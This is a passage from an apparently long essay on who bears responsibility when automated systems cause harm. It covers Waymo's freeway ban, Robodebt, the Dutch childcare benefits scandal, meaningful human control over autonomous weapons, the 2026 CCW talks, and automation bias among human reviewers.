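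The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November, after construction zone incidents that began in the spring. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. That month, a car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée sped up through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Nobody would blame the couple, although they were the people nearest the controls.

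Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars to update their software, and went back to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three cars drove into another construction zone, on US 101. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department imposed the bar on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, and stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. (Its published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so its good record on city streets does not answer the department's concern.)

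The department did not have to prove that any particular person deserved blame. If a human driver ignores the cones, the state can take away his licence, but other drivers carry on. Waymo's cars share their software, so it makes sense to stop them all at once, and the company that can fix them bears the consequences. That is a better result than in Tempe, but it does not establish who decided in July that the cars were ready, or why the repair failed. In its recall filing, Waymo said only that the cars had put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zones, or both.

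### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used simple arithmetic in an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits honestly for the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gave A$1,000 for each, so she seemed to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits, and she received a demand for money she did not owe. She then had to prove the calculation wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

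The scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026) reports that some went without food or took their own lives as a result. It also reports that officials twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, for a debt of more than A$14,000.

In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a first settlement. As the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, stop pursuing invalid debts, and accept a declaration that some of its decisions had not been validly made. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and said it should have been obvious that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income. But The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’*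 (2021) reports that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

In 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. In 2024, a separate investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. The government fined or demoted some of those still in their jobs but could not penalise those who had left.

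The victims' lawyers appealed against the first settlement, which SBS notes had not taken the commission's evidence into account. On 23 June 2026, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages A$3,800 each for about 125,000 registered claimants. In this case the explanation came before most of the compensation and helped to produce it.

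Blame has been assigned less satisfactorily. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland announced the agreement as attorney-general, called the scheme "illegal and immoral", and attributed it to the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. She was accepting blame on behalf of her opponents, which is a small concession for a minister.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

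The Dutch tax office used software to score childcare benefit claims by risk and select some for officials to check. Dual nationality could count against a parent. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), officials then treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly or paying too little of their own contribution, and stopped their benefits without giving reasons. Many parents had to repay all the childcare benefit they had ever received.

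DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Some lost their homes or marriages, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

The software influenced whom officials suspected, but people decided what happened to those under suspicion. Officials demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this until 2019. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) quotes one speaker at the hearings as saying, "They were not automated decisions," and adding, "Someone purposefully made that decision." An accurate risk score would have spared some innocent parents, but those who had made a small mistake would still have faced ruin.

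In January 2021, the whole Dutch cabinet resigned, which DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) describes as "a gesture intended to show responsibility". The resignation had little effect on the prime minister, Mark Rutte. An election was already due in March, and he stayed on as caretaker, his party won, and he formed the next government. Also in January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax office, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity.

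A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice (House of Representatives, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*). This is probably accurate, but blaming all three branches makes it easy for each person in them to feel only slightly to blame. There were also more specific failures. Ministers and members of parliament could have acted on the warnings the National Ombudsman had been publishing since 2010.

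An explanation does not repair the damage either. When the inquiry reported, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, the first witnesses to testify, who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

### Paying without being at fault

Compensation is the easiest of these things for the law to arrange because nobody has to be at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove, a court may presume it. Courts must also take into account that a product can keep learning after it is sold. The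 parents of a child injured by Matthias's galloping robot pet could have a claim even if nobody was to blame. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it will apply to products that go on sale after that date.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone who received a false debt notice like those in Australia. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm, for instance by unlawfully rejecting a job applicant, but withdrew it in 2025.

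In the United States, cases like Tesla's depend mostly on state law, and the rules may become more favourable to manufacturers. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026).

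Under no-fault compensation, a company that pays quickly may never have to say what happened, and it can treat small payments as a cost of doing business. If lawmakers make compensation easier to get, they should also require companies to disclose what went wrong. Families now often learn this only by refusing to settle.

### A real gap, or people avoiding responsibility

In each of these cases, somebody could have known better and had the power to act, so none is a clear example of a responsibility gap. Uber knew that its software would make mistakes and that some drivers used their phones. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times. Australian officials had a legal warning, and Dutch officials had the ombudsman's reports.

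Robodebt is especially poor evidence for Matthias's argument, because averaging an income is simple arithmetic and nobody needed to understand a neural network to see the mistake. Blame was hard to assign because of the number of people involved, secrecy and immunity, which are all problems much older than computers.

But the cases cannot show that such gaps never occur, because inquiries and trials mostly happen when somebody suspects wrongdoing. If a machine killed someone even though its makers had been careful, the company might well pay the family, and the case would probably never reach a jury.

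Waymo's freeway incidents come closest to a real gap in responsibility. If a car had killed a road worker the first time one drove into a closed lane, and Waymo had tested carefully for construction zones, perhaps nobody would have deserved blame. But by November Waymo had already recalled its fleet for that fault, so it could not have claimed to have had no warning if a worker had died then.

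## Meaningful human control and autonomous weapons

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hoped to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping machines under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, wrote in 2015 that people, not computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted this principle, which was easier to agree on because nobody had worked out in detail what it required.

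Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what meaningful human control is, beginning with cases that fall short of it. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is part of the process, but she has too little information and too few options to have control. The same is true of an officer who fires in response to the word "threat". An operator who makes a real choice may also lack control if she doesn't know what the weapon can do. A law that names her as the responsible person doesn't give her control, and only makes it easier to blame her unfairly.

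### Tracking and tracing

Their account adapts a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons to act differently and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go out, because his fear does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but someone else implanted them, so the process is not his own.

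Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which a person acts. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Under *tracing*, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

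Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record is not enough to show it. Researchers once trained a program to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and it did so very well. Then they found that it relied on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that has so far hit only soldiers might likewise be recognising them by something that farmers also carry. To find out, a tester has to change the relevant fact and see whether the weapon's behaviour changes.

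Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car, but she is responsible for the crash if she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person understand both the machine and her own role. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that moral decisions are the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets this condition, even though everyone means well.

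### A missile, a gun, a drone and Murphy

A pilot identifies an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile that follows the heat of its engine. The missile cannot respond to moral reasons, but the pilot has already considered them, and little can change in a flight of twenty seconds. The missile tracks her reasons as long as it follows the aircraft she chose rather than a hotter one nearby. If she knows when it could follow the wrong aircraft, and knows that she will answer for the shot, the tracing condition holds too.

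Some warships have guns that, in automatic mode, fire at anything that approaches like a missile. Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told AFP that people oversee such systems without approving each shot. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that he considered the risks fairly limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures. The captain wants to destroy missiles, and hardly anything else there behaves like one. Near a busy airport, the same gun with the same software might fire at a passenger plane, so whether it tracks her reasons depends on where she switches it on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a driverless car that can't cope with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control on a road without any.

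The third case is a drone that an officer releases for six hours to find enemy radars and dive onto them. Gisel worries that such a weapon might strike a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. The officer wants to destroy radars only where this would not do excessive harm to civilians, but the drone responds only to radar signals. She can check the area before launch, but her information goes out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance in any hour that civilians will move in beside a particular radar, the chance is about 1 in 3,500 during a missile's twenty-second flight and about 26 per cent over the drone's six hours.

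The drone can still meet the tracing condition. If the officer understands all this and knows that she will be answerable, the deaths trace back to her and she deserves blame. But she does not have meaningful control over the drone, because it cannot respond to the facts she cares about. The same drone might meet both conditions if it were used for ten minutes over open desert.

Some scholars, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, would reject all autonomous weapons unless a person approves each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, because they will then send a weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require anyone to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that current procedures are sufficient. Before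 each launch, a general would have to judge whether the weapon could obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could shut it off at once, and she might not be able to judge these things even if the procedures required it.

Murphy, with his visor down, is the strangest case. The software responds to a range of facts about who is dangerous, but it does so on behalf of Norton and Sellars. Murphy does not know that it is firing, so its actions cannot be traced back to his understanding. His position resembles brainwashing, in which, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it, behaviour responds to "*someone's* reasons". Neither condition requires the human in control to be the one holding the gun. Norton understands the software, and once he also accepts that others may blame him for what it does, Murphy could count as being under Norton's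 meaningful control. For most of the film Norton does not accept this, and OmniCorp encourages the public to credit Murphy. Anyone who promises human control over a weapon should therefore have to say which person has that control.

### Whether the conditions are too vague

The two conditions leave a lot undecided, including whose reasons count, which ones count, and how reliably a system must respond to them. According to the review *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the original account's only limit on whose reasons count is that they must belong to human beings.

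Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, on their account, a war criminal can have meaningful human control over a weapon. A commander might know that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands both it and her role. This result makes sense if the aim is to find someone to convict, but it is much less useful for protecting civilians.

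*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) traces part of the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "reasons", which can mean the considerations that actually move somebody or the ones that ought to. On the second meaning, the criminal commander's weapon is not under meaningful control, because it ignores the reasons she should have had. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) relays the argument for this reading, and also the complication that a system can respond perfectly to what someone wants at the moment while failing to serve her longer-term aims. For example, a drone might hit every vehicle its operator picks out and so ruin the commander's plan to win the town's support. The second meaning fits better with what campaigners want, but people who disagree about which attacks are right will then also disagree about which weapons are under control.

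A more practical worry is that an army could meet the conditions only on paper, for example by satisfying the tracing condition with a training certificate and a signature, much as Champagne and Tonkens's general signs for whatever her robots do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven foresaw this, and said that a strict legal duty achieves little if commanders do not feel that the weapon's actions are their own. A tester could check an officer's understanding directly by showing her fifty situations from the weapon's trials and asking what it did in each. If she gets fifteen wrong, she does not understand the weapon, even if she has a training certificate.

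Somebody must still decide how much human control counts as meaningful. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to turn the conditions into engineering requirements, noted that nobody had yet described general properties that a designer could build to meet them. Courts have made the vague standard of "reasonable care" usable by deciding thousands of cases. But few attacks in war come before a court, so governments would have to set the standard for human control beforehand, in treaties or in their own rules.

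### The case that machines could break fewer laws

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out the best case for autonomous weapons in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He compared them with real soldiers. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating non-combatants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war because they are afraid, angry or vengeful.
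2. A machine has none of these feelings, and since it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait until it is sure before it fires.
3. Engineers can program a machine to check every attack against the laws of war.
4. So machines could eventually break these laws less often than soldiers do.
5. If they do, armies have a strong moral reason to use them.

Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a component that would sit between the targeting software and the trigger and block unlawful attacks. He thought machines could do better than people in some limited roles, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

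The first premise is hard to dispute, but fear and anger cause only some of the wrongs. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians, six out of fear or anger and four because they mistake them for fighters. A machine would avoid the first six, but if it mistook civilians for fighters three times as often as the soldiers did, it would kill twelve. The governor would not prevent these deaths, because it would apply the law to the same wrong information. Arkin's conclusion therefore depends mainly on how well machines recognise people and what they are doing, which is the ability the Red Cross doubts most.

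Arkin's case for robot soldiers, like Oldman's, partly supports remotely piloted drones too, because their pilots don't need to shoot first to save their own lives. An angry pilot might still fire unlawfully, but engineers could fit the governor to her drone to block unlawful shots without ever starting an attack itself. The remaining reasons for autonomy are speed and unreliable radio links. These matter most in defence against incoming missiles, which is also where delegation worries people least.

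### The Red Cross's reply

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," Red Cross official Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

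The argument about unpredictability starts from the law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. That person can't weigh harm to civilians without knowing which civilians will be nearby. Arkin's supporters could accept a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, because nobody can show that such weapons break fewer laws than soldiers do.

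Defenders of autonomous weapons would resist the ban on targeting people. Gisel points out that a person's legal status can change between the moment a soldier activates the weapon and the moment it fires. The law protects a combatant who surrenders or is wounded in that time, but an autonomous weapon may not be able to respond to the change. A defender can reply that engineers might teach a machine to recognise raised hands, and that frightened soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering. This reply is fair about raised hands but less convincing about a wounded man who is still lying on his rifle. In any case, somebody would have to demonstrate that a machine has this ability.

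Gisel also says that these weapons reduce human beings to data. This ethical objection resembles Sparrow's claim that killing by robot is contemptuous, and it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

The Red Cross also fears that autonomous weapons will end up with people who abuse human rights, a concern that does not depend on how good the machines become. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminal organisations could get them too. Whoever captured or copied one of Arkin's robots could remove the governor and keep the rest. Arkin compares armies of careful soldiers with well-built machines, but a treaty has to deal with everyone who might obtain the weapon. Criminals do not sign treaties, so a ban would help only if it led governments and companies to make fewer of these weapons.

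### What diplomats cut from the experts' report

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether to add a protocol specifically for them. The CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

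In early September 2026, after three years' work, a group of governmental experts agreed on a report setting out "elements for an instrument". On 26 September, the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had weakened it on the last day. According to Xinhua's account of the story, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), the changes were made in a meeting closed to cameras and outside observers. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and they made changes faster than small delegations could follow.

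The deletions included requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that their users take ethics into account. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) led with another deletion, a requirement that people review targets selected by AI before an attack. According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, said the diplomats had also cut references to how states design and develop the weapons, and the ideas that people should be able to explain and trace what the weapons do. The text now covered only international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, rather than international law as a whole.

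The report still recognises that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with humanitarian law, and it limits weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But the cuts removed much of what would have defined "control". A weapon must be predictable to track a commander's reasons, and she must be able to explain its behaviour before what it does can be traced back to her understanding.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

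The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch wanted the conference that began in Geneva on 16 November to launch a year of negotiations on a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

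Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposed mandate as it shrank:

| Stage | What the parties would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to codify existing law, adding rules "where appropriate" |
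| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had supported the first version. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, even after the others had stopped asking for a binding text. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after extending the experts' work by two years. They are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

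The number of countries counted as wanting a treaty depends on what they are asked to support. By September, 76 had supported negotiations on binding rules. At the conference nearly 100 did, according to a report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In October, 163 had approved a UN General Assembly committee resolution that, in the Red Cross's words, called on states "to negotiate an instrument", which can also mean a text without legal force.

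ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had sought a compromise. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays that report, says that China, Iran and the European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among countries that had preferred a non-binding agreement, so some of this support may have been weak.

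Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold thinks that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did this in 2008, when they concluded their own treaty outside the CCW. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after fighting, dates from 2003. A separate treaty could have stricter rules, but the countries most opposed to it could decline to join. Those countries are already members of the CCW, where they can veto anything they dislike.

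### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the department to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) both criticised it for being as unclear on this point as the 2012 version.

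The directive's wording differs from "meaningful human control" in two ways. It concerns what a weapon's design allows, so it does not require anyone to approve a particular attack. It also refers to judgement, which a commander can exercise when she launches a weapon even if she has no control over it afterwards, as with the drone that searches for six hours. A single level of judgement would not suit every weapon, since a ship's captain can't consider each incoming missile as carefully as a strike on a bridge. The word "appropriate" allows for this, but it lets the department decide what is appropriate for its own weapons.

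The detailed rules are stricter than the phrase suggests. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. Personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The homing missile would be exempt because a person picks its target. So would the defensive gun, if an operator supervises it and it fires only at objects, not people. The drone would need approval. This is roughly how the tracking condition sorts the three, although nothing in the directive forbids a six-hour search if the commander intends one. (It doesn't cover landmines at all.)

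American diplomats in Geneva helped to cut several provisions that resemble these rules, and the rules themselves may not last in the United States. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The government had not published a new version by late September. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

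The memorandum came during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to the models, citing the risk of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with the government and its contractors, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. A legal battle followed. The assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, a provision widely seen as a response to Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports only that agencies "may" end them.

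The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders and the officers under them, not a private company, should decide how the country fights. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. But a supplier can also refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product can't do safely. The two conditions matter in this dispute because they require the same person to have both knowledge and responsibility. The company knows most about where its models fail, but the officers will answer for the deaths. If the government overrules the company's limits, at least one of those officers has to learn what the company knows. Otherwise the programmers and commanders will be in the position that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which nobody meets the tracing condition.

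## Whether a person who reviews the machine really decides

Like armies, banks, hospitals and welfare offices promise human control, and they keep somebody who can overrule the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that every legal regime it compares relies on this safeguard. But the power to overrule doesn't help a reviewer who would not notice the machine's mistakes.

### What the law requires

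Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, the article applies to decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect the person significantly. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

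The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. A bank could buy a credit score from another company, have a clerk type "refused" whenever the score was low, and claim that the clerk had decided.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline, treating the details as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not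 explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring (Michalsons).

The ruling resembles Moor's view that a decision belongs to whatever has the power to settle it. By the same reasoning, the software decides when an officer fires every time the word "threat" appears on her screen. But the judges did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, and that reliance is hard to judge from outside. A clerk who follows 99 per cent of the scores may be accepting them without thought, or may be carefully checking a very good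 program.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, welfare and the courts. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

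In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts most of the old prohibition on solely automated decisions. It defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", so a clerk who only types "refused" does not count as involvement. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they inform those people, let them contest the result and have a person intervene on request. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. People who do not know that they can ask, or are too ill or tired to, may never have a person look at their case.

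### Why reviewers go along with the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but doctors are prone to it too. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

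These figures show that experts who could read the images themselves often failed to correct a wrong answer. They cannot show how many patients are harmed in practice, because the product did not exist and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong so often.

Part of the reason is that checking takes time and effort. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

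Checking is harder still when reviewers can't see how the machine reached its answer, because they have to do the whole job again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not reliably help reviewers and sometimes make them trust wrong recommendations more.

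Reviewers may also follow the machine to avoid blame. If a judge releases a man whom the software rated as dangerous and he kills somebody, news reports will mention the rating. If she follows the software's advice and sets bail that a harmless man cannot pay, probably nobody will find out that he was harmless. Suppose a reviewer expects *b* times as much blame for wrongly overruling the machine as for wrongly following it. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will overrule it only when she thinks the probability that it is wrong exceeds *b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 4, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure that it is wrong, so she will approve some decisions that she believes are probably mistaken.

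Warning people about automation bias, as the AI Act envisages, may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions some physicians received, and those physicians scored significantly lower.

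Reviewers can also overrule a machine often and still not catch what is wrong with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair program or a discriminatory one. Both groups followed the advice 55 per cent of the time. Because their rejections did not depend on whether the program discriminated, their review did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, the researchers found that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Article 14 would count them as overseers with the power to disregard the output, and they used that power, but not for the purpose it was given.

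### Approval in seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims for treatments that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches.

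Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care, because the review came after treatment. Some of this is reasonable, since a doctor has little to weigh when a claim plainly has the wrong code. But in such cases the program is deciding, and the doctor's signature gives patients a false idea of what happened to their claims.

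The second case is about decisions to kill. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a program called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the officers, the main check was that the target was a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten people was marked in error.

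The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. This conflicts with the officers' account, and an outsider cannot easily tell which is right. If the officers' account is accurate, a reviewer who spent ten minutes confirming that a target was male would have had no more control than one who did it in 20 seconds. About 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

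### Judges who disagreed with the score

Judges are much more willing to depart from a machine's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believed was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real criminal cases, run in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and staff gave the judge a printout of the defendant's scores and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, used nine facts about a person's age and criminal record to predict whether he would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The judge chose between release on a signed promise to return and cash bail, which can keep people who cannot pay in jail.

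Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge's choice differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24 per cent when the judge had the printout. The judge therefore paid some attention to the recommendation, but set cash bail about as often either way, in roughly a quarter of cases.

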